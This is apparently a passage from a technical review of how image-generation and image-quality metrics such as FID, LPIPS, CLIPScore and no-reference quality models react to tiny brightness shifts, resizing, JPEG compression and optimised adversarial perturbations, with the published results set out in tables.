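Even if all the score changes have the same sign, a ranking can stay the same. In *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners*, Lam, Li and Lyu (2026) write the new gap between two generators as the old gap, plus the shift in the first generator's average, minus the shift in the second's. If brightening adds 0.44 points to both averages, the gap doesn't change. The ranking can change when the metric responds more strongly to one generator's images, or when only one generator's images become brighter.

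The second case can happen by accident. Generators compute colours as fractions, which software then converts to whole numbers. Rounding down instead of to the nearest whole number makes an image about half a level darker on average. Two research groups whose software rounds differently could therefore give a metric slightly different versions of the same pictures.

Someone who only wants a high score can score both versions of every image and submit the better one, without knowing in advance whether brightening raises or lowers the score. If rises and falls balance, this adds half the mean absolute change to the average score, or 0.22 points for VQAScore, 0.37 for CLIPScore and 1.5 for DSGScore. If PixArt-Sigma's images respond like those of Stable Diffusion 3, its CLIPScore would rise from 25.78 to 26.15 and overtake Stable Diffusion XL's 25.93, though the pictures would look the same.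 Zhang and Wan warn of this "potential for metric exploitation", but they don't attempt it in their experiment.

### The missing control

The paper reports no control in which a metric scores the same unaltered image twice. Without one, readers have to assume that the brightening caused all of the measured change. That is reasonable if the software always returns the same score for the same file, but some setups don't. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles images in different batches, and some VQA models choose their answers partly at random.

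Rescoring can reveal problems unrelated to the image. Lam and colleagues used GPT-4o as one of their metrics, and their software recorded failed requests as scores of zero. With those zeros included, varying the wording of the caption made the scores for a scene differ, on average, by 60.6% of their mean. After they replaced the zeros with new scores, the figure fell to 47.6%, so GPT-4o was still sensitive to wording, but less than they had first measured.

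In other cases a repeat confirms that the scoring is stable. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reran a metric that detects objects and checks their colours. The verdict was the same for all but six images, and those six differed because people had seen JPEG copies. JPEG compression alters colour values slightly, so saving the brightened copy as a JPEG in a one-level test would add other changes to the uniform one.

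Zhang and Wan give the generators' settings, such as 28 denoising steps for Stable Diffusion 3, but not the file format, the numerical precision or the exact networks the three metrics use. They also don't say whether DSGScore used the same questions for both versions of an image. Generating new questions for the brighter copy could by itself change the score.

Scoring an identical file twice would not rule out rounding as a cause. Many networks run in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results coarsely. In bfloat16, a common format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If a model's raw score for the word "Yes" falls in that range, one rounding step moves a VQAScore near 50 by about 1.6 points. Two runs on an identical file can round the same way and give the same score, while almost any change to the image might move the raw score to the next step.

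A second control, which raises or lowers each colour value by one level at random, would separate these effects. If scores moved as much as they did under uniform brightening, the metric would be generally unstable under small changes. If they moved much less, as the gradient calculation usually predicts, the metric would be responding to brightness itself.

### Brightness tests on newer metrics

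The experiment covers one change, one generator and three metrics. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication on newer alignment metrics or on preference models, which are networks trained on people's choices between images. The most similar experiments use brightness changes that people can see, so they show which way scores move but provide little evidence about sensitivity to a single level.

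In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested general multimodal models that grade how well an image matches its prompt. They used 500 images from DALL-E 3, 100 in each of five categories. Brightening the images raised GPT-4.1's average grade by 6.4% for animals and 4.2% for people, and left it almost unchanged for outdoor scenes. GPT-4o's average rose by 13.7% for indoor scenes but fell by 2.2% for people. Across the five models in the main results, the average rose in 22 of 25 combinations of model and category.

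These are signed averages, so rises and falls within a category cancel out, leaving a net shift in one direction. The count of 22 probably overstates how regular that shift is. The experiment used brightness and contrast factors between 0.9 and 2.3 and reported only the most effective factor in each setting. A factor of 2 raises a colour value of 100 to 200, which is a hundred times the one-level change.

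Lam and colleagues found a similar tendency in computer-generated rooms. They rendered 300 fixed 3D scenes under each of eight lighting set-ups, the brightest giving about 38 times as much light as the darkest. Lighting brightness had a correlation of 0.84 with the mean score shift across 19 alignment metrics, including VQAScore and many versions of CLIP. The set-ups also differed in other ways. In addition, strong light can reveal objects that were hard to see, so some of the increase may be justified.

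The shifts sometimes differed between generators. With one version of CLIP, a scene generator called Scenethesis led another, I-Design, by 0.91 points under city lighting and trailed it by 0.91 points under night lighting. Each result was statistically significant on its own, but neither was after Lam and colleagues corrected for the 110,295 comparisons they had searched, so the reversal may be due to chance.

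The evidence for preference models is indirect. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models that fill in missing parts of pictures, on examples selected using different preference models. GPT-4 then rated the brightness of the results. BrushNet's results were rated 79.2 when the examples were selected using HPSv2 and 73.5 when they were selected using PickScore. For FLUX.1 Fill, the ratings were almost equal, at 76.6 and 76.1.

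Yuan and colleagues conclude that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright images and PickScore to dim ones, and they trace this to the preference models' training data. In a sample of HPSv2's data, preferred images were 1.4 points brighter than rejected ones, while the difference in PickScore's data was 0.006 points. The first difference could explain HPSv2's higher scores for bright images, but the second is so close to zero that it doesn't obviously explain PickScore's higher scores for dim ones. The training in the experiment also changed composition and colour, so the experiment doesn't isolate brightness.

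These results make it unlikely that the signs are purely random when the change in brightness is large, and the direction seems to vary from metric to metric. It is unknown whether this holds for a change of a single level. The hot rod's score went down, but that image was chosen for its extreme change, so its result can't be generalized to the other 999.

The one-level test would be better if it reported signed changes and included a comparison edit. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, do both for five caption metrics, using mild blur as the comparison, though all their edits are visible. The one-level test would also be worth running on newer VQA models, since DSGScore depends on such models' answers. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were very sensitive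 to simple changes such as moving the picture sideways.

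## Tests that shift, resize or recompress an image

Researchers tested full-reference metrics with a one-pixel shift years before Zhang and Wan brightened images by one level. In the most thorough of these tests, from 2022, Ghildyal and Liu measured how well people notice a small shift and how often it changes a metric's ranking of images.

They cut a 256-by-256-pixel patch from each of 50 photographs, then cut it again with the window moved by zero to nine pixels. Each participant saw 50 pairs side by side and judged whether the two patches were the same. Two of the 32 participants failed a check, which left 1,500 responses, 150 for each size of shift. Participants judged the patches to be the same in 80.7% of responses at one pixel, 26.7% at five and 10.0% at nine. They knew that some pairs might differ, so they were probably more alert than people normally are when looking at pictures.

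### How often a shift reverses a comparison

For the metrics, Ghildyal and Liu used BAPPS, the collection of human choices behind LPIPS. Each of its 36,344 samples has a reference patch and two distorted versions of it. They moved both distorted versions sideways, left the reference in place, and cropped all three to the same size so that no blank edge appeared. Let *a* and *b* be a metric's distances from the reference to the two distorted versions before the shift, and *a′* and *b′* the same distances after it. The rank-flip rate over *N* samples is

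$$\text{rank-flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of samples with } (a-b)(a'-b') < 0}{N}$$

The product is negative when the shift reverses the metric's preference, and the table gives the percentage of cases in which this happens. SSIM is a hand-designed formula that compares brightness, contrast and structure. DISTS is a learned metric that pools its features over the whole image, which makes their exact position matter less. PIM, introduced in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), was trained on neighbouring video frames, between which objects have often moved slightly.

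| Metric | Agreement with people, 256-pixel images | Flips after 1 pixel, 64-pixel images | Flips after 1 pixel, 256-pixel images | Flips after 3 pixels, 256-pixel images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel differences | 62.92 | 12.27 | 3.59 | 10.82 |
| SSIM | 61.41 | 13.08 | 3.16 | 13.73 |
| LPIPS | 68.59 | 6.79 | 2.81 | 3.84 |
| DISTS | 68.83 | 5.57 | 2.85 | 4.03 |
| PIM | 67.45 | 1.63 | 0.79 | 2.52 |

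After a one-pixel shift, LPIPS reversed its preference in about one in 15 comparisons on images 64 pixels wide and one in 36 on images 256 pixels wide. One pixel is 1.6% of the width of the smaller images and 0.4% of the width of the larger ones. SSIM, which is not a learned metric, was more fragile. With a one-pixel shift, it reversed its preference only slightly more often than LPIPS on the larger images, but with a three-pixel shift it did so more than three times as often.

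A flip counts as an error only if people would have kept their choice. Ghildyal and Liu showed viewers one example, and nobody switched, but they did not collect new choices for the whole set. The assumption that people would keep their choices is reasonable, because they can notice that a picture has moved without preferring another one.

Flips can also be frequent even when a metric's average accuracy barely changes. In the 2020 tests of PIM, a three-pixel shift on 64-pixel images lowered LPIPS's agreement with people's choices by only 0.27 points, while Ghildyal and Liu found that the same size of shift reversed 9.70% of its preferences. Many flips must have involved images on which people were divided, or have corrected wrong answers about as often as they spoiled right ones. Each flip still changes the result for a developer comparing those two images.

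Ghildyal and Liu applied the same shift to every sample, so these rates measure accidental sensitivity and not the optimised worst case.

### Making metrics tolerate shifts

Ghildyal and Liu then redesigned LPIPS to reduce aliasing. They started with a version built on AlexNet, an older image network whose first layer has a stride of four. After they retrained it on 256-pixel images, its rank-flip rate was 2.87% and its agreement with people was 70.65%. They then halved the first layer's stride, widened the padding around the edges slightly, and added BlurPool, a filter that smooths a layer's output before the network discards positions. These changes lowered the rank-flip rate to 1.46%. Reducing the first layer's stride to one lowered it to 0.66%, and moving the blur ahead of the activation function (the step that sets negative values to zero) lowered it to 0.57%. Agreement with people was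 then 70.48%.

The padding matters because a network can get absolute positions from the edge of an image. A more elaborate padding scheme did not help, and learned blur filters left the rate between 2.63% and 2.95%. In the pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring positions, keeping the largest value and then blurring gave better shift tolerance than averaging and blurring, but lower agreement with people.

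BlurPool also cut the flip rate in other networks, from 3.01% to 0.66% with VGG-16, from 2.67% to 0.82% with ResNet-18, and from 7.41% to 2.03% with SqueezeNet. On separate data from an image compression contest, a one-pixel shift caused 90 flips with the original LPIPS, 59 with a retrained copy, 17 with the redesigned one and 13 with PIM. PIM was also steadier on 64-pixel images, where a redesigned LPIPS still flipped in 3.48% of cases. Training on slightly shifted pictures and changing the network are therefore both workable ways to reduce flips.

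Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, measured how far an image must shift before a metric's score indicates a visible difference. They used human ratings of distorted images to put all the metrics on a common scale, and measured the threshold on that scale at which people begin to see a difference. For photographs, people needed a shift of 0.23 degrees of visual angle. LPIPS reached the threshold at 0.05 degrees, DISTS at 0.13 and PIM at 0.15, although the uncertainty for DISTS and PIM was about as large as the values themselves. When the same photographs were rotated, all six metrics tested reached the threshold at less than a quarter of a degree, while people needed 3.6 degrees.

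Some later measures search for matching content instead of comparing fixed positions. *Elastic3D* (2025), which converts ordinary video to stereo, searches along a line for the best-matching patch before comparing colours, and the score stays fairly good for shifts of up to about 13 pixels. Such a measure cannot detect a misplaced object, so *Elastic3D* checks positions with a separate score.

In virtual staining, where software predicts how a tissue sample would look under a different dye, the two images rarely line up exactly. *From Pixels to Pathology* (2025) found that a five-pixel shift cut SSIM by 47.9% although the diagnosis stayed the same. *HAPS* (2026) makes misalignment a standard test for similarity metrics in this field, with shifts of 1.3 to 10.2 pixels, rotations and elastic distortions. It calculates how much of a metric's full range the mildest distortions use up:

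$$ES_k = \frac{|M_k - M_0|}{|M_{max} - M_0|}$$

*M*₀ is the median score without distortion, *M_k* the median at distortion level *k*, and *M_max* the median at the highest level. A value near 1 at the lowest levels means that the metric gives slight and severe misalignments nearly the same score.

### Resizing an image before scoring it

Routine resizing can change an image's colour values. The Inception network behind FID takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so software has to resize images of any other size, and programs do this differently.

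A program that shrinks an image by a factor of four should compute each new pixel from a wide neighbourhood of old ones. Pillow (PIL), a common Python image library, widens its bilinear filter to eight pixels along each axis. The PyTorch and TensorFlow functions in popular FID programs kept the filter at its original width of two pixels along each axis, so each new pixel stood for a block of 16 old ones but depended on only four of them. The resulting aliasing made hair noisy and glasses frames jagged.

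In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) measured the effect on FFHQ, a set of 1,024-by-1,024-pixel face photographs, and on faces generated by StyleGAN2. They used Pillow's bicubic filter, which also adapts its width, as the standard. Lower FIDs are better.

| Resizing function | Real photographs against the same photographs resized with Pillow bicubic | Generated faces with this function, real ones with Pillow bicubic | Generated and real faces both with this function |
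|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Keeping single pixels, no filter | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The first column of figures compares photographs with themselves, so every FID should be zero. PyTorch's function gave 4.36, which is worse than the 2.98 that StyleGAN2's faces received under matched resizing. The next column covers the case where one group publishes the features of the real photographs and another resizes its generated images with different software. StyleGAN2's FID then rises from 2.98 to 7.45.

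Using the same resizing function for both sets removes most of the difference, but the cruder functions still give slightly better scores. Parmar and colleagues suggest that careful resizing preserves more detail, so more flaws can affect the FID score. The choice of function could also change which model scored best when they compared several saved versions of one model, and when they compared several ways of training StyleGAN2 on 2,000 faces.

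Resizing can also change the training data. Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ to 256 pixels with different functions, trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version, and used the same FID procedure throughout. The average FID was 6.21 with Pillow's bicubic filter and 5.13 with PyTorch's bilinear one. Two teams that report results on "FFHQ at 256 pixels" may therefore have worked on slightly different tasks.

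### Saving an image as a JPEG

JPEG compression stores colour at reduced resolution, divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds away fine detail. A quality setting controls how much it discards, and even at 100 some information is lost. (Rounding to whole colour values without JPEG is almost harmless, and changed FID by less than 0.01 in the tests by Parmar and colleagues.)

Saving real 256-pixel FFHQ photographs as JPEGs at quality 75, Pillow's default, produced copies that looked the same as the originals, but the FID between the two sets was about 21. Recent generators for these faces typically differed from one another by less than one point in FID.

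Compression can also improve the score. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches stored as JPEGs of quality 75. The generator learned some, but not all, of the traces of compression. Its output had an FID of 4.00 when saved without loss and a better 3.48 when saved as JPEGs of quality 87.

The effect was much larger in *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* (Shenoy, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which compared 42,000 generated bird pictures with a set of real photographs in JPEG format. FID fell from 13.29 for the uncompressed pictures to 10.57 at JPEG quality 90 and 6.47 at quality 80, even though the pictures lost detail. In the same test, FD-DINOv2, which uses FID's formula with features from a newer network, DINOv2, fell only from 401.5 to 397.6.

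These shifts are much larger than the random variation in FID. Dufour (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained and sampled several hundred networks with different random seeds and found a typical spread of 1% to 2%. Dufour advises treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. Compression lowered FID by 13% for the churches and 51% for the birds, though Dufour studied different images and generators.

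Trying several quality settings and reporting the best score is a small search. Shenoy and colleagues tried six settings, each applying one rule to every image, whereas an attack on FID can choose each colour value separately.

### How honest teams get different scores

*SysNoise* (2023) found that OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, three widely used programs, decode the same JPEG file into different colour values. The choice of decoder probably matters less than the choice of resizing method. In tests on image classifiers, *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) found that decoding had much smaller effects than the resizing method, which could lower accuracy by 1% to 2%.

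The teams may then choose resizing functions with the same name and still get different images. According to PyPI's *FID calculation in PyTorch with proper image resizing and quantization steps*, face photographs resized with other libraries' bicubic filters had FIDs of 6 or more when compared with the same photographs resized with Pillow's. Even the same function in the same library could give different results. Before version 0.17 of PyTorch's image library, its *Resize* function by default smoothed Pillow images before shrinking them but did not smooth tensors, PyTorch's own format for arrays of numbers. It now smooths both by default, according to the function's documentation.

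That change does not affect every FID program, because the ones Parmar and colleagues examined call a different PyTorch function. To give researchers a common procedure, they released clean-fid, a library with fixed resizing and ready-made statistics for common datasets. IQA-PyTorch, a collection of image metrics, includes this procedure but also keeps a "legacy" mode with the older resizing. A paper that reports only "FID" therefore doesn't specify which resizing method it used.

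Research on image compression still has no single protocol. Three papers from 2026 report FID on the same collection of photographs, CLIC 2020:

| Paper | What goes into the FID calculation | Software or resizing |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Fused Prior Transfer for Controllable Generative Image Compression* (2026) | patches of 256 by 256 pixels from two overlapping grids | pytorch-fid |
| *Preserve to Compress* (2026) | similar patches, with the second grid only for images at least 384 pixels on each side | TorchMetrics |
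| *Source-Anchored Visual Autoregression for Extreme Image Compression* (2026) | one central square of 512 by 512 pixels from each photograph | Lanczos filter, short side reduced to 512 pixels |

Each paper treats all the methods it compares the same way, so its own ranking is fair in this respect. Copying a score from one paper into another's table would make the comparison unfair, especially since FID also depends on the number of images or patches.

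No protocol suits every purpose. Shrinking a very large picture to 299 pixels removes the detail that a high-resolution generator is supposed to add, so *RectifiedHR* (2025) reports one FID for whole images and another for random crops. *MorphGen* (2025), which generates microscope images of cells, compares its FID with the FID between two sets of real images prepared in the same way. This makes results from different pipelines easier to compare, but it cannot correct for a step that affects only the generated images, such as saving them as JPEGs.

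A new benchmark can specify the whole evaluation procedure from the start. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) supplies 50,000 captions, statistics for a million real images, and the evaluation code. It prepares the real images with a central crop and Pillow's bicubic filter, and uses FD-DINOv2 as the main score. It also requires researchers to disclose any training that uses DINOv2 features, because a generator can learn to match those features directly, which careful resizing does not prevent.

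## Optimised changes to image quality metrics

The tests so far applied the same fixed change to every image. Researchers can also optimise the change for the metric, and usually for each image, to get closer to the worst case. They have pushed the scores of widely used quality metrics far outside their normal range by altering pixel values by only a few levels.

### How a search finds a damaging change

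The fast gradient sign method takes one full-size step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and computes a new gradient after each, so it can follow a score that curves. Any colour value that has strayed beyond the budget then returns to the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection" in the name. To raise the score *Q* of an image *I*, the search repeats

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_I\, Q(I+\delta_t)\big)\Big)$$

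where α is the step size and "clip" enforces the budget. To lower the score, it subtracts the step instead of adding it.

PGD needs access to the metric's weights. An attacker who can only submit images and read their scores has to estimate the gradient from those scores. Nudging the colour values one at a time would take 150,528 extra scorings for a single gradient of a 224 by 224 image. Practical methods try far fewer directions or do without a gradient, as the single-pixel search by Su and colleagues does. They are still slow. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that score-only attacks on no-reference metrics need nearly 10,000 scorings per image. For public benchmarks, though, full access is a realistic assumption because organisers usually publish the metrics they use, as *IOI* (Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin, 2024) points out.

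### The Inception Score and FID

These two scores describe a whole set of images, so a direct attack would have to adjust thousands of images together. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) instead attacks the images one at a time, with a simpler goal for each.

The Inception Score is low when Inception gives every image similar label probabilities. The first search therefore changed each photograph to lower the probability of whichever label was currently most probable, until the probability was spread over many labels. For FID, the search moved each photograph's Inception features as far as possible from their original values. It began with a small random change, because the distance is zero at the unaltered photograph and gives no direction to follow. Both searches took 100 PGD steps. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled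 collection, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images.

| Images | ImageNet: Inception Score | ImageNet: FID | CIFAR-10: Inception Score | CIFAR-10: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 250.74 | 0 | 11.54 | 0 |
| Photographs, budget 0.005 | 3.08 | 3,013.33 | 2.62 | 142.45 |
| Photographs, budget 0.01 | 2.88 | 7,929.01 | 2.50 | 473.19 |
| Optimised noise | 136.82 | 1.05 | 94.87 | 9.94 |

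On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the budgets correspond to about 1.3 and 2.6 levels out of 255. An 8-bit file stores only whole levels, so it could hold changes of up to one and two levels within these limits. The smaller budget is close to the one-level change that Zhang and Wan used, except that the search chose whether to raise or lower each colour value. For comparison, JPEG compression at quality 75 gave an FID of about 21 in Parmar and colleagues' tests on other photographs. The worst-case FID may be well above 7,929, since the search increased FID only indirectly.

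The last row of the table comes from the opposite experiment. Alfarra and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted the colour values, with no limit on the size of the changes, until the Inception features nearly matched those of a real photograph. The pictures still looked like noise, but as a set they had an FID of 1.05 against ImageNet. This is possible because Inception reduces each picture to 2,048 features, so a vast number of meaningless pictures have almost the same features as a real one.

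For the Inception Score, they picked a random label for each noise image and adjusted the image until Inception assigned that label confidently. At CIFAR-10's size, the noise scored 94.87, eight times the score of the real photographs. The score rises with variety, and the noise images were spread over all of Inception's labels, while CIFAR-10 covers only ten kinds of object.

If good images can get bad scores, a poor result may reflect an invisible difference in processing, and a rival could sabotage a comparison. A high score doesn't guarantee quality if bad images can also get one. This second problem matters more for selection and training, because both favour high scores.

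Alfarra and colleagues also ran a search that could alter only the random input to StyleGAN2, a face generator, so every image was one the generator can produce. FID rose from 2.65 to 31.68, and the faces developed obvious flaws. They repeated the search with truncation, which keeps the generator close to its average output and makes faces cleaner but less varied. FID then rose from 21.33 to 34.10, while the faces still looked good. They take this as evidence that FID misjudges visual quality, but it is weaker evidence than the pixel attacks because truncation reduces variety, which FID is meant to penalise. They also propose R-FID, which replaces Inception with a version trained on attacked images.

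### LPIPS and its successors

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, attacked LPIPS in both directions. In one attack, they measured the LPIPS distance from each of 30 photographs to a slightly noisy copy. They then used a search to pull each photograph towards a completely different picture without exceeding that LPIPS distance from the original. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the resulting images looked wildly different from the originals and were 16.2 times as far from them in Euclidean distance as the noisy copies were.

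The second attack maximised the LPIPS distance while allowing only a small Euclidean change. On average, the LPIPS distance between a photograph and its nearly identical copy was 3.12 times the mean distance between different photographs in the set.

Kettunen and colleagues traced both results to the shape of the metric near an unaltered image. LPIPS is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero and its response to a small change depends on the curvature. Averaged over ten photographs of 400 by 400 pixels, the curvature in the most sensitive direction was 4,540 times the mean over all directions. The response to random noise depends on the mean curvature, so a test with noise would miss almost all of this sensitivity. Other directions had almost no curvature, and the first attack could move the image a long way along them. The researchers' own metric, E-LPIPS, averages LPIPS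 over random transformations of the images and was much harder to attack.

A large change in distance may not change which of two images a metric rates closer to a reference, so *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) counted rank flips. The attack altered the image closer to the reference until the metric rated the other one closer. PGD could change each colour value by up to 3.8 levels. The paper used the 12,227 BAPPS samples on which every participant had chosen the same image, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The percentages in the table are of the samples on which the metric's original ranking matched people's.

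| Metric | Flips under PGD | Flips after a single-pixel edit | Flips under an attack built for LPIPS (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel differences | 24% | 43% | 12% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% | 26% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% | – |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 66% | 43% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% | 33% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 100% | 31% | 11% |

DISTS withstood PGD better than any other metric in the table, but editing one pixel flipped two thirds of its correct judgements. The single-pixel figures probably overstate the risk for ordinary pictures. Turning a black pixel white in a 64×64 image is a root-mean-square change of 4.0 levels, slightly more than the largest change PGD could make. In a 256×256 image, the same edit is a change of 1.0 level.

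Making a metric tolerate shifts gives it limited protection against optimised changes. Ghildyal and Liu's redesigned LPIPS rarely changed its preference after a one-pixel shift, but PGD flipped 81.9% of its correct judgements on a second collection of 64-pixel images, compared with 84.7% for the original. The gap was wider at 256 pixels, where PGD flipped 48.3% for the redesign and 73.3% for the original.

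The last column of the table covers attacks that transfer from one metric to another. Ghildyal and Liu began with a search that shifts pixels slightly, and kept 2,726 images on which it had fooled LPIPS without visible damage. They then added 20 PGD steps, also aimed at LPIPS, and tested the other metrics on the results. PIM, one of the metrics least affected by one-pixel shifts, flipped in 39% of cases. WaDIQaM-FR, another learned metric, flipped in only 11%, although PGD had flipped all but a handful of its correct judgements when aimed at it directly. A metric that resists transferred attacks may therefore still be very vulnerable to direct ones.

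Some newer similarity metrics compare the embeddings of whole images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such metrics agree with people about which of two images is more similar to a reference. When a search could alter the reference by up to 4 levels, agreement fell from 85.1% to 0.0% with one version of CLIP, and from 90.2% to 1.1% with DINO, a network trained on images without labels. Guessing would give 50%, so the search could produce the wrong answer almost every time.

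### A benchmark of 15 no-reference metrics

Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, ran nine attacks on 13 image metrics and two video metrics. All nine were designed to raise scores, the usual goal of people who exploit metrics. Four were based on the fast gradient sign method, three of them using repeated steps. Two others kept the changes inconspicuous, one by placing them in textured areas and the other by holding the squared pixel difference fixed. The remaining three produced universal perturbations, which are single noise patterns that an attacker can add to any image. Antsiferova and colleagues built these patterns on three collections and tested them on three others, which included 1,000 small images and 24 full-HD videos.

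To compare metrics with different scales, they rescaled the scores of unaltered images to run from 0 to 1 and gave all the metrics a similar distribution of scores. The absolute gain is the average rise after an attack. A second measure, the robustness score, compares the room a score had to move with the distance it actually moved:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_{10}\frac{\max\{1-Q(I'_i),\ Q(I_i)\}}{\left|Q(I'_i)-Q(I_i)\right|}$$

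An *R* of 1 means scores typically moved by a tenth of the available room, and an *R* of 0 means they typically moved by all of it. The last two columns below use the energy distance, which measures how far an attack shifted the whole distribution of scores. A negative value means scores fell.

| Metric | Absolute gain, all attacks | Robustness score, all attacks | Shift from an optimised universal pattern | Shift from repeated gradient steps |
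|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 0.986 | −0.390 | 1.403 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.152 | −0.024 | 1.203 |
| RankIQA | 0.184 | 0.843 | 0.295 | 1.063 |
| MetaIQA | 0.241 | 1.168 | 0.183 | 1.307 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.702 | 0.632 | 0.836 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.521 | 0.449 | 0.943 | 1.190 |
| FPR | 2.591 | −0.229 | 1.705 | 3.344 |

Every metric was susceptible to optimised changes. FPR's score rose on average by more than two and a half times the range of its scores on unaltered images. Antsiferova and colleagues recommend MANIQA, MetaIQA, NIMA, RankIQA and the video metric MDTVSFA as safer choices.

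MANIQA is at the top of the ranking partly because the ranking uses the average gain over nine attacks. Universal patterns lowered MANIQA's scores, which pulled down its average. Under repeated gradient steps, it ranked 12th out of 15, while CLIP-IQA, sixth by average gain, ranked first. Someone who wants a higher MANIQA score would use the attack that works, so the average is a poor guide to the worst case.

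Antsiferova and colleagues found that the more robust metrics tended to crop or resize their input. MetaIQA is robust but does neither, and it has a relatively small network. The researchers did not test these explanations by changing one feature at a time, and the 15 metrics differ in many other ways. Resizing could plausibly disrupt a ready-made noise pattern, but a gradient search can take the resizing into account.

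### From one noise pattern to attacks without access

Universal patterns are attractive to cheats because they're fast to apply. In *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022) created one pattern for each of seven metrics. They treated the colour values of a 256 by 256 noise image as network weights and trained them on 10,000 photographs to raise the metric's score. To attack a larger picture or a video, they tiled the pattern across it.

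On 200 other photographs, the pattern for PaQ-2-PiQ achieved on average 70% of the gain of a separate 1,000-step search for each image, in 0.1% of the time. That average covers eight strengths, most of them clearly visible. A single pattern for all images is much less effective than separate searches when the change has to be subtle. At the lowest strength, about 5 levels, the pattern added 4.2 points and the separate search added 28.2, so the pattern achieved only 15% of the gain. At about 26 levels, the pattern added 42.3 points and the separate search added 56.8.

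Shumitskaya and colleagues also added the patterns to 20 videos before compressing them. Four of the seven metrics were vulnerable, including MDTVSFA, which had the best correlation with human ratings in an established benchmark. SPAQ was the most stable. In the later benchmark of 15 metrics, MDTVSFA was among those recommended and SPAQ ranked 12th by average gain. Much of the same team carried out both studies, but the first used one kind of attack on compressed video, while the second averaged results over nine kinds. A claim that a metric is robust is of little use unless it specifies the attack and its strength.

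Raising every score by a similar amount leaves the ranking of images intact. *Beyond Score Changes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore attacks the ranking itself. Its method first chooses a target score for each image to change the order as much as possible, then alters the images to reach those targets. On four no-reference metrics, the rank correlation between scores before and after the attack was negative, so images that scored higher before the attack tended to score lower after it. The attack required full access to the metrics.

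SEGA, the attack by Liu and colleagues, does not need the target metric's weights. It uses the gradients of three other metrics instead, on the assumption that metrics built for the same task have similar gradients. A single gradient contains much detail specific to one network, so SEGA computes gradients for ten noisy copies of the image on each of the three metrics and averages all 30. It then changes the image in one step of size 0.03, about 7.7 levels, leaving out colour values with small gradients and places where people would easily notice a change. It needs only the target's score for the original image, to decide whether to push the score down or up.

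SEGA changed the scores of DBCNN, a no-reference metric, by an average of 10.5 points out of 100, and the changed scores had a rank correlation of 0.562 with the originals. With only one stand-in and no averaging over noisy copies, the change was 7.0 points and the correlation was 0.836. Most of the further drop in correlation came from averaging over noisy copies rather than from adding stand-ins.

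The results varied with the target. Against LIQE, which uses a transformer, the correlation stayed at 0.831. On a second collection of photographs, an older universal pattern disrupted the ranking of the metric LinearityIQA more than SEGA did, with a correlation of 0.560 compared with 0.800 for SEGA. Attacks that can query the target's scores may also be stronger. One moved DBCNN's scores by 41.2 points, but it took 30 seconds per image, compared with 1.3 seconds for SEGA.

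### Whether the true quality stays the same

To call a new score wrong, one has to know what the right score would be. Let *H* be the rating people would give an image. The error that an attack adds is

$$\big[Q(I') - Q(I)\big] - \big[H(I') - H(I)\big]$$

Most studies treat the second bracket as zero. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that people see no significant difference in quality when changes stay within the budget. This is hard to dispute for the changes of one or two levels that cut ImageNet's Inception Score to about 3, but it is less certain for larger changes.

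Limiting the change to each colour value does not guarantee that the change is invisible, because people notice noise in a clear sky that they would overlook in grass. Shumitskaya and colleagues found their universal patterns noticeable at high strengths. SEGA's altered images had average SSIM values between 0.84 and 0.88 when compared with the originals, where 1 means identical. Visible damage should lower the score, so a reported gain understates the metric's error and a reported drop overstates it.

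The benchmark of 15 metrics used SSIM and squared pixel differences to estimate visual damage, but these measures agree poorly with human judgements. Shumitskaya and colleagues instead evaluated the one-step attack IOI in a study with 685 participants. IOI confines its changes to fine detail and reduces them in smooth areas. Participants thought its videos looked better than those from earlier attacks that were equally fast and raised scores by the same amount. This comparison ranks the attacks, but calculating the second bracket would require ratings of the original and altered images on the metric's own scale.

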